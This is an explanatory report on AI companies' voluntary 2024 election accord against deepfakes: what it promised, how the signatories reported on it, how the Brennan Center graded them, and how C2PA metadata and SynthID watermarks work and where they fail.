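# AI companies' voluntary commitments for the 2024 elections, and whether they were kept

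## What the companies promised before the 2024 elections

On 16 February 2024, at a security conference in Munich, twenty technology companies announced a voluntary agreement called the Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections. Seven more joined later. The signatories promised to limit the making and spread of AI fakes that could mislead voters during that year's elections. The accord has eight commitments but sets no penalties for breaking them and no numerical targets. Between late 2023 and February 2024, several of the same companies also announced their own election rules, such as bans on using their chatbots for political campaigning, and these were often stricter than anything in the accord.

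Whether the companies kept their promises depends on the wording, much of which commits them to less than the title suggests. Most of the verbs in the text are weaker than the title's "combat."

### Why the companies acted

The companies made their promises partly because so many elections were due in 2024. Their accord, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections* (Munich Security Conference, 2024), opens by stating that more than 40 countries and over four billion people would choose their leaders that year. In Microsoft's *Meeting the moment* (2024), the company's president, Brad Smith, counted more than 65 nations with elections from March onwards. *Review of the 2024 Super-Cycle Year of Elections* (Asplund, Bicu and colleagues, 2025) later counted 74 national elections in 62 countries, in which a record 1.6 billion people voted. The four billion figure probably covered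 everyone living in the countries concerned, including children.

On Sunday 21 January 2024, two days before New Hampshire's presidential primary, thousands of voters in the state answered the phone and heard what sounded like President Joe Biden telling them to save their vote for November. The recording was a deepfake, which is an image, video or recording made or altered, now usually with AI, so that a person convincingly appears to do or say something they never did. The FCC's *Forfeiture Order* (2024), a penalty decision by the US telecommunications regulator, describes how the calls were made. Steve Kramer, a political consultant, emailed his script to a street magician at 8:57 on Saturday morning and had two versions of the recording by 10:13. The magician made them with software from ElevenLabs, a voice-cloning company, and received $150. By Sunday evening a calling firm had placed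 9,581 calls, with a caller ID that pointed to a former chair of the state's Democratic Party.

The regulator fined Kramer $6 million for the false caller ID, not for the cloned voice. In June 2025, a state jury acquitted him of voter suppression and impersonating a candidate (Ramer, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, 2025).

Slovakia had a similar scare four months before the robocall. On 28 September 2023, two days before the parliamentary election, a video circulated in which Michal Šimečka, leader of the liberal party Progressive Slovakia, and the journalist Monika Tódová seemed to discuss rigging the vote. The video was crude, with a still picture, subtitles and poor sound. *Slovak election targeted by pro-Kremlin deepfake hoax* (Kőváry Sólymos, 2023) traces it from a private Telegram account to the public channel of a former justice minister,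 where it appeared at 12:05, and then to Facebook, where a former member of parliament posted it at about 3 p.m. Fact-checkers at the news agency AFP started work at 3:45 p.m. and published their finding shortly before 10 that night. The video drew more than 100,000 views.

After Šimečka lost, journalists asked whether a deepfake had swung an election for the first time. In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) consider it too simple to say that the deepfake decided the result. The exit polls that had Šimečka ahead probably undercounted supporters of the winner, Robert Fico, many of whom distrust pollsters. Only 18% of Slovaks trusted their government before the vote, and more than half already believed stories about election manipulation. The fake did benefit from coming out during the pre-election silence period, when Slovak law keeps the media from discussing the campaign.

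The case for alarm in early 2024 rested more on how cheap and quick fakes had become to make than on any election result that a fake had changed. Microsoft's AI for Good Lab had spent under $20 on computing time to produce videos of Smith giving speeches in Spanish and Mandarin, neither of which he can speak.

A voluntary pledge also gave the companies something to show lawmakers who were considering regulation. Congress had passed no law on AI in politics, but legislators in some 32 states had introduced bills on election deepfakes since the start of the year, according to a count by the advocacy group Public Citizen cited in *Tech giants pledge action against deceptive AI in elections* (Bond, 2024).

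### Who signed, and who did not

Adobe, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and TikTok drafted the accord. The Washington Post obtained a copy three days before the launch, and its report, republished by Stars and Stripes (2024), did not list X (formerly Twitter) among the signatories. X had signed by the launch that Friday. *Tech giants sign voluntary accord to combat election deepfakes generated with AI* (O'Brien and Swenson, 2024) called this one of the day's biggest surprises, since X's owner, Elon Musk, had sharply cut its content moderation teams.

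The launch press release, which Truepic (2024) posted, lists the accord's first 20 signatories. OpenAI, Stability AI, ElevenLabs, Adobe, Anthropic and Inflection AI make generative AI tools. TikTok, Snap, X and LinkedIn run services where a fake would spread. Google, Meta and Microsoft do both. The other seven were Truepic, Trend Micro, McAfee, IBM, Amazon, Nota and Arm. This breadth was, in theory, the accord's main strength, because a fake made with one company's product usually reaches the public on another's.

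The Munich Security Conference's undated web page, *A Tech Accord to Combat Deceptive Use of AI in 2024 Elections*, lists 27 signatories but no joining dates. The seven additions are Gen, GitHub, Intuit, LG AI Research, NetApp, TrueMedia and Zefr. Zefr's press notice of the same title is dated October 2024. If Zefr signed then, the accord had less than three months left to run.

Twenty-seven signatories is a generous count, because three of them are Microsoft and its subsidiaries LinkedIn and GitHub, and others had little to do. Arm designs processors, NetApp sells data storage, and Intuit makes accounting software. According to the press release, the commitments apply "where they are relevant" to a company's services. The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University's law school, later graded the signatories in *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) and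 marked Arm "not applicable" on the commitments about content.

Some important companies did not sign, including Midjourney, which ran one of the most popular AI image generators, and Telegram, where the Slovak fake first appeared.

### What the accord covers

The signatories limited their promises to "Deceptive AI Election Content". The term covers convincing AI-generated audio, video or imagery that deceptively fakes or alters the appearance, voice or actions of a candidate, election official or other key figure in the election. It also covers convincing AI-generated media that misinforms voters about when, where or how to vote.

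The accord does not cover written text, so a chatbot that gives a voter the wrong polling date in writing does not breach it, but an AI-made video with the same wrong date is covered. For the same reason, the accord excludes AI-written news stories, fake comments and campaign emails. It also excludes misleading edits made without AI, although the signatories acknowledged that these "cheapfakes" can do the same damage. The signatories that run platforms promised to take care with satire, art, documentary and political expression, so they could still allow an AI parody of a politician.

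The accord also covers only certain products. It applies to publicly accessible, large-scale platforms, "open foundational models" (models that anyone can download and run), and large social or publishing platforms. It excludes research models and demonstrations, as well as models intended primarily for sale to other businesses. The business exclusion is hard to apply because AI companies commonly sell the same model both to the public, through an app, and to firms that build it into their own products. The signatories named nobody to decide which products are covered, so in practice each company decides for itself.

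The accord would have covered only part of each incident described above. The magician made the Biden recording, AI-generated audio of a candidate, through the website of ElevenLabs, which later signed the accord, so the promises about generating tools would have applied. But the recording was sent by telephone, and the promises to detect and respond to fakes cover only the signatories' own online platforms, so no company would have had a duty to catch it before it reached voters. Nobody knows which tool produced the Slovak fake, so no toolmaker could have been held responsible for it. Meta would have had to look for it on Facebook and respond, but it would still have circulated on Telegram.

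The signatories listed seven goals before their commitments: prevention, provenance (recording where content came from), detection, responsive protection, evaluation, public awareness and resilience. Readers can easily mistake these goals for the commitments, and some of the launch coverage quoted them that way, but the goals are more ambitious. Under "responsive protection", for example, the companies describe "swift and proportionate responses" to incidents. In the matching commitment, they promise only to be "seeking to appropriately address" what they detect, with no mention of speed. Under "evaluation", they describe a collective effort to learn from what happened. No commitment covers this directly, though a promise to share best practices comes close.

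The widest gap is in prevention. No commitment requires an image generator to refuse, for example, to draw a candidate stuffing a ballot box. Smith, explaining the accord on Microsoft's behalf, read the first two commitments as a call for stronger safety controls, including blocked prompts and rapid bans for abusive users. Under the text, companies are to work on ways of identifying AI media and to assess their models to improve their controls, but no specific control is required. A generator that makes election fakes on request may therefore fall short of the prevention goal and of Smith's reading without putting its maker in breach.

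All eight commitments run "through 2024". The signatories included no renewal clause and set no date for a final report. The Munich Security Conference, which describes its role as coordinating and supporting the signatories, held a discussion among them in Rio de Janeiro in November 2024. By the time it helped organise a roundtable on the accord in February 2025, the commitments had lapsed. No election after 2024, including the US midterms of November 2026, falls under the accord. Companies therefore cannot breach it in those elections, though their conduct can show whether their habits lasted.

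### How the verbs set the bar

Several of the commitments use technical terms. Metadata is information attached to a file, such as who made it, when and with which program. In signed metadata, a cryptographic signature protects that information against tampering. The common industry standard for signed metadata is C2PA, named after the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity. A watermark here is a software-readable pattern hidden in the pixels or sound itself; Google's version is SynthID. Metadata and watermarks are both provenance signals, machine-readable marks that show where a piece of media came from. A classifier is a program that estimates whether AI made a piece of media, without relying on any mark left by its maker.

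The companies promised to be "working toward attaching machine-readable information, as appropriate" to their own output. A company could keep this promise for years without finishing the work, and could choose which products to include. The companies also promised to be "seeking to detect" deceptive content on platforms, which a platform could do without finding any. The lists of methods that follow are introduced with "might include" or "may include", so no single method is compulsory.

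Some of this hedging is fair. No detection tool catches every fake, so "seeking" to detect them is about as much as a company could honestly promise. That does not justify hedging about marking a company's own output, which the company controls. A month before the accord, OpenAI had announced that it was attaching C2PA metadata to pictures from its image generator DALL·E 3. The signatories could have made a firm commitment to mark at least images by a given date, but they chose softer wording.

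Read at their weakest, the eight commitments ask for very little:

| Commitment | Weakest action that satisfies the wording | Evidence that would show real action |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Develop and implement technology to reduce the risks, including provenance signals | Support work on a provenance standard, keep some money in research, and have a plan to mark AI output later | A dated list of products whose output carries a mark; outside tests that find the mark in downloaded files |
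| 2. Assess models for election risks | One internal, unpublished review of each model in scope | Published assessments with methods and results, and the changes to the model that followed |
| 3. Seek to detect deceptive content on platforms | A form on which users can report suspected fakes | Number of fakes found and how; the share of known fakes that a platform catches in an outside test |
| 4. Seek to address appropriately what is detected | A published policy, applied at the company's discretion | Counts of items labelled, removed and left up, with the time each decision took |
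| 5. Foster resilience across the industry | Share some best practices with other signatories and explore ways to share tools | A working channel for warnings, and cases where one company's alert led another to act |
| 6. Be transparent with the public | One blog post that explains the company's policy | Regular reports that give the same figures each time |
| 7. Continue to engage with civil society and experts | Keep attending events the company already attended | Names of the groups, dates, and decisions that changed as a result |
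| 8. Support public awareness | A help page or a grant to a media-literacy group | Money spent, people reached, and some measure of whether they got better at spotting fakes |

The accord required only what is in the middle column, so it is very hard to show that a signatory with relevant products broke a commitment outright, unless it did nothing at all. Several companies did much more than the accord required. A more useful test is how far each company exceeded that minimum, and whether anyone outside the company can confirm it.

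### The companies' own election rules

The separate rules that companies announced in late 2023 and early 2024 are easier to check, because many of them are plain prohibitions or plain promises about a product:

- OpenAI (2024) barred developers from using its models to build campaigning or lobbying applications, chatbots that pose as candidates, or anything that discourages people from voting.
- Google undertook to restrict the election questions that its chatbot Bard would answer, and to make YouTube creators disclose realistic AI content, in Google's *How we’re approaching the 2024 U.S. elections* (2023).
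- Meta would block new political ads in the last week of the US campaign and make advertisers disclose certain uses of AI, as Clegg wrote in *How Meta Is Planning for Elections in 2024* (2023), and in February 2024 it added a plan to label AI images that carry industry-standard markers.
- Anthropic, which published Anthropic's *Preparing for global elections in 2024* (2024) on the day of the accord, already banned campaigning and lobbying with its chatbot Claude, and it now added automated detection of such use and a redirect to the voting-information site TurboVote, according to Nunwick (2024), in *Anthropic introduces election policies for AI chatbot Claude*.
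- Microsoft opened a web page where candidates could report deepfakes of themselves, and said it would remove deceptive AI election content from LinkedIn and its gaming network.
- TikTok did not allow AI fakes of public figures in political or commercial endorsements, as Bond noted.

The companies' own rules differ in tone from the accord. When a company writes "We don't allow" something, an outsider can test that by trying to do it. The rules also cover subjects the accord leaves open, especially what chatbots write to voters, which OpenAI, Google and Anthropic each addressed in some form.

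However, usage policies also have a weakness, because a company can rewrite its own at any time without asking a co-signatory. OpenAI even announced its campaigning ban as provisional, to last until the company knew more about how persuasive its tools were. An assessment of these rules should therefore cover how long each one was in effect and whether the company enforced it during that time.

### First reactions

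Politicians who spoke at the launch were mostly positive about the accord. Kyriakos Mitsotakis, the Greek prime minister, called it a step in the right direction (Munich Security Conference, 2024). Věra Jourová, a vice-president of the European Commission, was more guarded, welcoming voluntary action but adding that the Commission would insist on full compliance with the law.

Reporters and campaign groups were less enthusiastic. O'Brien and Swenson called the accord "largely symbolic" and noted that the companies had not committed to ban or remove deepfakes. They also suspected that its vagueness had helped to attract such a varied group of companies. That seems right, and a stricter text might well have lost X's signature. Bond observed that the accord mostly described work already under way. This makes it harder to credit the accord with results, since a company could honour several commitments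 by carrying on as before.

In Public Citizen's statement on the launch, *Tech Accord Will Help Protect Elections from AI*, executive vice president Lisa Gilbert said that self-policing would help but was not enough, and asked the companies to hold back text-to-video tools until safeguards existed. The day before, OpenAI had unveiled a tool that makes realistic videos up to a minute long. Nicole Gill, who runs the campaign group Accountable Tech (2024), said that voters had needed labels on AI content "yesterday" and that no strong labeling standard was in place.

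The most detailed criticism came from the Brennan Center (2024), which called the pledges "entirely unenforceable". It objected that the accord omitted text, and that the signatories included Meta and Stability AI, which give away models that anyone can run without supervision, so neither company can know who uses them or for what. It noted that half of the signatories had made similar promises to the White House in July 2023 and had since reported too little for anyone to judge the outcome. Its main complaint was that companies had no duty to report progress and outsiders had no benchmarks to measure it by. It acknowledged that robust follow-through could make a real difference to voters.

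Responding for the companies, Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, told O'Brien and Swenson that each firm "quite rightly has its own set of content policies" and that the accord was not meant to impose the same rules on all of them. He added that nobody in the industry thought a company could cope with a new technology by trying to find every item that might mislead someone.

A professional network and a short-video app have different users and different problems, so a single removal rule for both would probably be a bad one. That is a reasonable reply to those who wanted a ban, but it doesn't address the Brennan Center's request. The Brennan Center asked for monthly reports on several items, including how much AI content companies removed, how often they blocked users from making election material, and how many moderators they employed for each language. Companies with quite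 different content policies can still publish the same kinds of figures. The signatories had promised "transparency to the public" but left each company to decide what that would include.

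## What the companies reported about their own progress

The accord required no reports, so most of what the signatories told the public about it came in response to three requests: one from a US senator in May 2024, one for the accord's website that September, and one from the Brennan Center in December. All of it is self-reported, and nobody outside the companies checked it.

### Senator Warner's letters, May 2024

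Mark Warner, the Virginia Democrat who then chaired the Senate Intelligence Committee, applauded the accord at its launch. Three months later he told reporters that it was time for the companies to "show us the beef" (CyberScoop, *AI companies promise to protect our elections*, 2024). On 14 May, Sen. Mark Warner's office (2024) announced that he had written to all the signatories, by then 26. He gave them ten days to reply.

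The full letter, reprinted in the Falls Church News-Press' *Sen Intel Chairman Pushes Companies to Follow Through on Commitments* (2024), has nine questions. Warner asked how each company marked AI media made with its products, what it had done to educate voters, and how many people had engaged with those efforts. He also asked how the victim of an impersonation could report it, and whether the platforms would join a common database of content that broke their rules. He did not ask how companies assessed their models for election risks, although that is the accord's second commitment.

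Twenty companies replied, according to *Chairman Warner Shares Responses from AI Companies* (2024), which Sen. Mark Warner's office published on 7 August. Gen, Inflection AI, NetApp and Nota did not. GitHub and LinkedIn are on neither list, probably because Microsoft, which owns both, answered for them. If they count as having replied, the total is 22 of 26, which matches the Brennan Center's figure of 85%.

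OpenAI's reply, by its vice president Anna Makanju (2024), is fairly typical. Over four pages, she described policies, partnerships and research by theme, without answering Warner's questions one by one. She gave no figures for how often people had tried to misuse OpenAI's products or how often the company had stopped them. She did acknowledge that OpenAI's classifier for spotting DALL·E 3 pictures was "less reliable" at telling them apart from those made by other companies' AI.

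Google vice president Mark Isakowitz (2024) wrote ten pages and followed the numbered questions, though he answered two by pointing back to the first. When asked about engagement in 2024, he gave the number of times YouTube had shown its election information panels in 2020 and 2022. He did not answer yes or no to the question about the common database. He wrote that AI raised questions no company could answer alone, and listed industry groups that Google belonged to.

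X made a more serious admission in its reply, written by Wifredo Fernández (2024). Nearly four months after the accord's launch, the company was still "working on product features" to let users label their own AI content, and was "exploring" ways to detect it. Most of the letter describes Community Notes, a system in which users write corrections that appear under misleading posts. Fernández did give figures for this system, reporting that about 3,500 notes attached to particular images or videos were showing on more than 331,000 posts. Community Notes therefore has measurable reach, but it depends on volunteers noticing the fakes.

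Warner accepted that many of the companies had clear policies and tested their models before release, but saw a "very concerning lack of specificity and resourcing on enforcement". Few gave users a clear way to report impersonation. He was most worried that the industry had no robust, standard way to share information about fakes, with the election less than 100 days away.

### The progress updates, September 2024

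The companies organized the second round of reporting themselves. The AI Elections Accord's *Progress Update* (2024), a page on the accord's website, contains 14 accounts by signatories of what they did about the eight commitments between February and September. The Brennan Center says that fewer than half of the signatories took part, which is correct only if Microsoft, LinkedIn and GitHub are counted as one company. X, Snap, Amazon and Stability AI were among those that contributed nothing.

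The companies used no common format. Only Google sorted its account by commitment number, and its headings stop at the seventh, so they leave out public awareness. Some accounts were specific. Microsoft reported more than 150 training sessions for political groups in 23 countries, with over 4,700 participants. Truepic, which makes software for verifying photographs, said it had helped the election encyclopedia Ballotpedia confirm the identities of more than 8,000 US candidates.

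Other reports had little to do with elections. LG AI Research wrote about launching ChatEXAONE, an assistant meant to make LG's employees more productive, and argued that the assistant "aligns with the core commitments" because it cites its sources. Nota, whose software helps newsrooms produce content, wrote three sentences, one of them about the television stations, newspapers and magazines it had signed up as customers.

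Meta reported that it was making its "AI info" label less prominent on posts that AI tools had only edited, by moving the label from the post itself into a menu. Readers can check this statement, which makes it more useful than several of the more flattering ones.

### The Brennan Center's request, December 2024

In mid-December, after most of the year's elections, the Brennan Center emailed all 27 signatories. It told each company which of the company's earlier statements it had found, asked what "specific actions" the company had taken since, and suggested going through the commitments by number.

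The Center says that 12 companies responded. The correspondence it later published, which opens with Amazon's reply from Ellen Schrantz (2025), also covers 12 companies, but one of them is the data-analysis firm Palantir, which is not listed in the Munich Security Conference's *Signatories of the AI Elections Accord*. Palantir had signed only the 2023 White House commitments, which the Center was reviewing at the same time. Either the Center counted Palantir by mistake, or it left one signatory's reply out of the published correspondence.

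Several replies added little about elections. Google's only comment on the accord was that it "looks like you already have our latest update"; the rest of its long email was about the White House pledges. In May, its director for global election integrity had told CyberScoop that the company welcomed "external scrutiny". Inflection AI wrote only about the White House pledges and had not reported on the first two occasions either, so it never reported on the accord.

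Some companies gave figures. OpenAI, for example, estimated that in the month before the US election ChatGPT refused more than 250,000 requests for images of five leading politicians, including Donald Trump and Kamala Harris. This shows that the safeguard was active and often blocked requests, but not how well it worked, because OpenAI did not say how many such requests got through.

TikTok said that it found over 97% of the videos it removed in the third quarter of 2024 for breaking its "Integrity & Authenticity" rules before anyone reported them. Those rules cover much more than AI fakes, and the percentage leaves out any fakes that TikTok never found.

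In January 2025, Microsoft wrote that it had trained "over three thousand participants" in total, in more than 20 countries. Four months earlier, it had reported training over 4,700. The later figure may cover only its sessions on deepfakes, but Microsoft did not explain the difference, and nobody could require it to.

Taken together, the published replies give this record of who answered:

| Occasions answered | Signatories |
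|---|---|
| All three | ElevenLabs, Google, LG AI Research, Microsoft, OpenAI, TikTok |
| Warner and the website | Adobe, Anthropic, McAfee, Meta, Truepic |
| Warner and the Brennan Center | Amazon, Arm, Stability AI |
| Warner only | IBM, Intuit, Snap, Trend Micro, TrueMedia, X |
| Website only | GitHub, LinkedIn, Nota |
| Brennan Center only | Gen, Inflection AI |
| None | NetApp, Zefr |

Microsoft told the Brennan Center that it was also replying for GitHub and LinkedIn, so those two look worse here than they should. Zefr has some excuse too, because Warner's office never wrote to it, but there is none for NetApp on the public record.

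### How the Brennan Center graded the answers

In February 2025, a year after the launch, the Brennan Center published grades for all 27 companies. It explained its method in an appendix, the Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025). Its graders took each of the three occasions separately and gave a company one rating for each of the eight commitments:

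- **Met:** the company's claims covered the full breadth of the commitment and included plenty of specific actions.
- **Partly met:** the company offered some evidence, but it was too general or covered too little.
- **Not met, or no information:** the company sent no report, or sent one that did not mention the commitment.
- **Not applicable:** the company said that the commitment did not fit its business, or its products made it unreasonable to expect anything.

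The graders also used "not applicable" when a company had no fair chance to reply. They gave this mark to TrueMedia, a non-profit that ran a deepfake detector, for the December request because TrueMedia shut down in January.

The graders assumed good faith. They read the replies and any web pages the companies linked to, but did not check the claims against outside evidence. They were stricter where the accord's wording is binding and more lenient where it only suggests methods. They took each company's best rating for each commitment from any of the three occasions and combined these into a composite score.

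The results were poor even by this generous method. Companies that replied addressed an average of 66.4% of the eight commitments, which leaves about 2.7 overlooked (the Center says 2.5). Replies to Warner addressed somewhat more, at 75%, or six of the eight. Of all the "not met" ratings, 65.5% went to companies that filed no report on that occasion. The other 34.5% were for commitments that a company left out of a report it did file.

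The graders rated Google's two statements on public education differently. In its September update, Google wrote that it supported the Global Fact Check Fund and "numerous civil society, research, and media literacy efforts". The graders rated this "partly met" because they found no specific actions in it. In his letter to Warner, Isakowitz had described information panels on several Google services, a €25 million contribution to media literacy work in Europe, and support for the same fund. The graders rated this statement "met", and so was Google's composite score, which uses the better rating.

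The letter is far more detailed, so its higher rating is reasonable, but the example shows how much the ratings depend on presentation. Google wrote less about public education in September than in June, although it had done at least as much by then. When the Center quoted the September sentence in its appendix, it also left out the mention of the Global Fact Check Fund, which was the only specific item in the sentence and which the Center had counted in Google's favour when it appeared in the letter.

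The Center also made a small factual mistake in its main report, where it says the €25 million went to the Global Fact Check Fund. Isakowitz wrote that the money had helped launch the European Media & Information Fund. That fund had already supported 70 projects in 24 countries by June 2024. Google therefore almost certainly made the gift before it signed the accord, but the graders did not ask whether an action was new.

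The Center cited X and Stability AI as examples of vague reporting. Fernández had written that X's safety teams "remain alert to any attempt to manipulate the platform", without describing what they did. As evidence that it worked with other companies, Stability AI pointed to its membership of the Content Authenticity Initiative, an industry group that promotes provenance signals, but it named no project it had contributed to.

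Stability AI was much more specific elsewhere in the same email. It described filters for election-related prompts, a block on uploading pictures of key politicians, and signed metadata on images and video. These measures apply to people who use its models through its own interface. It described no equivalent safeguards for people who download a model and run it themselves, which was the Brennan Center's main worry about Stability AI when the accord came out.

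Anthropic's letter to Warner addressed seven of the eight commitments but not public awareness, so the graders marked that one "not met". Anthropic did not mention public awareness in September either, and it sent nothing in December, so the rating did not change.

Another of Anthropic's ratings looks harsh. The graders rated the first commitment, which concerns technology such as watermarks, "partly met", in part because Anthropic had described no tool for identifying where content came from. But its chatbot Claude produced only text in 2024, and the accord does not cover text, so "not applicable" would have been fairer for that part of the commitment.

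### What the grades can and cannot show

A low grade may mean only that a company did not report what it had done. Adobe's composite score for assessing its models is "not met" because, according to the Brennan Center's (2025) grading sheet, Adobe had not mentioned any evaluations. Warner had not asked about them, though Adobe could have raised the subject in its September update or in reply to the December email. Adobe may still have tested its image generator thoroughly.

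A company's silence does count against it on the sixth commitment, transparency to the public. Ignoring three invitations to inform the public is some direct evidence that the company didn't keep that commitment. The company could reply that it published what it had to say on its own website, which the accord's loose wording would allow.

A high grade may reflect a well-written letter or a lenient grader. Amazon is the clearest example. The graders rated its reply to Warner "partly met" for assessing its models, because they saw no evidence that it had examined its services for election fakes in particular. In January 2025, Schrantz wrote that Amazon had tested its new Nova models "across a range of threat domains", and named chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as the models' capacity for deception. Her email does not mention elections. The graders nevertheless rated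 it "met" for assessing election risks, which became Amazon's composite score. They may have found more on pages that Schrantz linked to, but nothing in the email justifies the higher rating.

Keeping the best of three ratings also hides cases where a company backed away from a commitment. If a company announced a strict rule in May and dropped it in the autumn, its composite score would still be "met". The Center describes much of its analysis as a study of how fully companies reported, and the method suits that purpose better than it suits checking whether a promise lasted until election day.

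The Center was open about most of these limits. It labelled its top rating "commitment met per self-report" and said outsiders often could not verify the companies' claims. Readers who see only the coloured table of scores can easily miss that label. The grades are good evidence of which signatories were willing to account for themselves and in how much detail, but weak evidence of what any of them did. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) scored the earlier White House pledges on what companies had disclosed publicly. That method makes a grade depend less on how well a company answers a letter, but it still leaves out anything the company keeps private.

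### Metrics and audits

To address these problems, the Brennan Center argues that any future accord should spell out what companies must report and how outsiders can verify it. It recommends that signatories pay into a common fund for independent audits, and that a board of experts from universities and civil society supervise the auditors. It also says civil society groups should help write the accord, which they did not do in 2024.

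The Brennan Center (2024) had already suggested that each company report figures on removals, blocked users and moderators, as well as how many people worked full time on identifying AI material and how much it spent on this. It also asked for the results of risk assessments and for any cases in which foreign governments had used the company's tools.

Common metrics would have made several of the replies described above easier to assess. If every company had been required to count training participants the same way, Microsoft's two totals would be comparable. OpenAI would have had to report how many requests for politicians' images succeeded, or at least an estimate from a sample, as well as how many ChatGPT refused.

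Numbers can mislead, but that doesn't justify publishing none. A platform that removes twice as many fakes as last year may have become better at finding them, or may be hosting more. A company judged on removals also has a reason to remove harmless parody. These are good reasons to choose the metrics carefully and to combine them with outside tests in which researchers use the product and record what it does. Companies could give an auditor, in confidence, details that could help people evade detection, such as exactly how a detection system works.

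A harder problem is that auditors need a standard to audit against. An auditor could confirm that a platform was, in the accord's words, "seeking to detect" fakes, but this would tell the public almost nothing. Funding audits would therefore achieve little unless the signatories also agreed to firmer commitments. Another common worry is that auditors would depend on the companies they examine. The common fund and independent board would reduce that dependence, though the companies would still decide whether to keep paying.

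The most practical objection is that stricter terms would drive companies away. Something like this happened in Europe when the European Commission wanted to turn a voluntary code on disinformation into a formal code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms. In January 2025, Google told the Commission that it would "pull out of all fact-checking commitments" before the code became formal, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2025).

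But Google objected to fact-checking commitments that were about to gain legal weight, and the Brennan Center's proposals on metrics are milder. Google had filed a report under the same European code that included quantitative information about its work, so at least one large signatory could report figures when a voluntary agreement called for them. An accord with required metrics and no legal penalties might have lost a few signatories, most likely some of those that reported least. That loss seems acceptable, since voters learn very little from the signature of a company that never reports.

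The accord expired without any such requirement, and campaigners were still asking for one before the 2026 midterms. Sen. Mark Warner's office (2026) published new requests to the industry in March 2026. In June, Verified Voting's *Open Letter re AI Elections* (2026) called on companies to issue periodic transparency reports. The letter says that "policies are not enough", though it acknowledges that some companies may already have suitable ones on paper.

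## Checking the promise to watermark AI images, video and audio

The accord's promise to mark AI content is the easiest to check from outside the companies, because anyone with the right software can download a file and look for the mark. By the US election of November 2024, most of the signatories with large image generators marked their images in some way. But taking a screenshot removed some of those marks, and the public had no simple way to read others.

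### How signed metadata works

C2PA (2025) calls its signed record a Content Credential, or manifest. A program that supports the standard writes one in four steps:

1. The program lists facts about the file, which the standard calls assertions. Every record must include an action, such as "created" or "edited", and a hard binding. The hard binding usually holds a hash, a short code that the program computes from the file's contents and that changes if the contents change.
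2. It gathers the assertions into one structure, the claim.
3. It signs the claim with a secret key. A certificate ties the key to a company, much as a certificate ties a secure website to its owner.
4. It stores the finished record with the image, video or audio, normally inside the file.

To check the record, a program recomputes the hash, tests the signature and looks up the certificate on a list of trusted issuers. If everything matches, the reader knows who signed the file and that nobody has changed it since. C2PA stresses that this does not make the record true. A valid record does not show that AI was involved either, because photographers use the same standard. Leica's M11-P, released in October 2023, was the first consumer camera to support it, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026).

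The hard binding exposes tampering, but it also makes the record fragile. A screenshot has no record, because the phone saves a new file of what is on the screen. Cropping a picture in an ordinary editor changes the file's contents, as does re-encoding it (compressing it again or converting it to another format), so the hash no longer matches. An editor that supports C2PA can sign a new record that lists the original as an "ingredient". Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig (2025) point out in *Adoption of Watermarking Measures for AI-Generated content* that social platforms often strip metadata from uploads to save bandwidth and protect users' privacy. Anyone can also delete the record on purpose, so a missing record doesn't show where a picture came from.

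The standard lets a company recover a picture's lost record by using either a key hidden in the picture as a watermark or a "fingerprint" of the picture kept in a registry. Kazempourradi, Mojtahedi and Mohseni (2026), in *Watermarks and Fingerprints as Soft Bindings for Content Provenance*, tested openly available tools of both kinds. When they altered a set of images, at least one of the two methods still worked on 69% of the copies. The standard detectors for one family of watermarks, TrustMark, also reported a mark in 5.9% to 15.3% of images that had none. In a working service, such an error could attach someone else's record to a picture.

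### How an invisible watermark works

Google DeepMind (2023) launched SynthID for images on 29 August 2023, nearly six months before the accord. The lab's engineers later described the system in detail in *SynthID-Image* (Gowal, Bunel and colleagues, 2025). After an image generator finishes a picture, a neural network called the encoder changes the pixels too slightly for people to notice. To check a picture for the watermark, a second network, the decoder, gives it a score, and a score above a set threshold counts as a detection.

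Google trained the two networks together. During training, it applied random edits to the pictures, so that the networks would settle on a pattern that survives them. If x is a picture, f the encoder, g the decoder and τ a random edit, training looks for the f and g that make the average of this sum as small as possible:

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) + ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1), while d(x, f(x)) ≤ ε

ℓ(g(τ(f(x))), +1) is the penalty for missing a mark, and ℓ(g(τ(x)), −1) is the penalty for detecting one in an unmarked picture. The condition after the comma keeps d, the visible difference between the original and the marked picture, below a small limit ε. A larger limit would allow a more durable mark, but people might see it. The encoder can also hide a short message, such as one identifying the generator that made the picture. Longer messages are harder to recover after an edit.

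Gowal and colleagues tested SynthID-O, a version of SynthID that Google offers to partners. They set the threshold so that the decoder would wrongly flag about one unmarked picture in 1,000. It found the mark in every unedited marked picture, in 99.98% after random edits, and in 98.06% after the harshest combinations of edits. The best competing method found its mark in 90.62% after random edits. These are Google's own figures, and the version in its products is different, but they suggest that ordinary cropping and compression rarely remove the mark.

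A determined person has better ways to remove a watermark. Gowal and colleagues write that perfect security is impossible and that they tried to make attacks difficult and expensive. Kazempourradi and colleagues cite a mathematical proof that attackers can erase invisible marks in pixels by adding noise to a picture and having software reconstruct it.

SynthID has smaller gaps too. Some edits with Google's photo tools, such as recolouring a small flower in the background, may be too slight to mark, according to Google's *We're bringing SynthID to Reimagine in Magic Editor* (2025). The same tools can also mark a retouched but genuine photograph, so a mark does not prove that the whole scene is fake. The detector can also be wrong. In October 2026, the British fact-checkers Full Fact (2026) reported that it had flagged five pictures shared by politicians as "made or edited" with AI, although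 the people who posted them said they were not. Google then updated the detector.

Services usually compress video again before showing it, which can weaken a watermark's faint pattern. Kazempourradi and colleagues describe the independent evidence on video watermarks as thin. With audio, metadata can be lost entirely. A signed record attached to the fake recording in the Biden robocall would never have reached the voters who answered, because a phone call transmits only sound. An audio watermark might have survived the call, but those voters had no way to check for one.

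### Why people can run open models without the mark

An open model runs on the user's own computer, outside its developer's control. Developers commonly add the watermark with separate code that runs after the model has made the picture. The user can delete that code, or run the model with another program that doesn't include it.

Gowal and colleagues say one advantage of separate marking is that a company can "simply turn on or off" the watermark. That is convenient for Google, which runs its generators on its own servers, but anyone who downloads a model can turn the watermark off too. Signed metadata suits open models even less, because a developer can't give every user its secret signing key without letting anyone sign files in its name.

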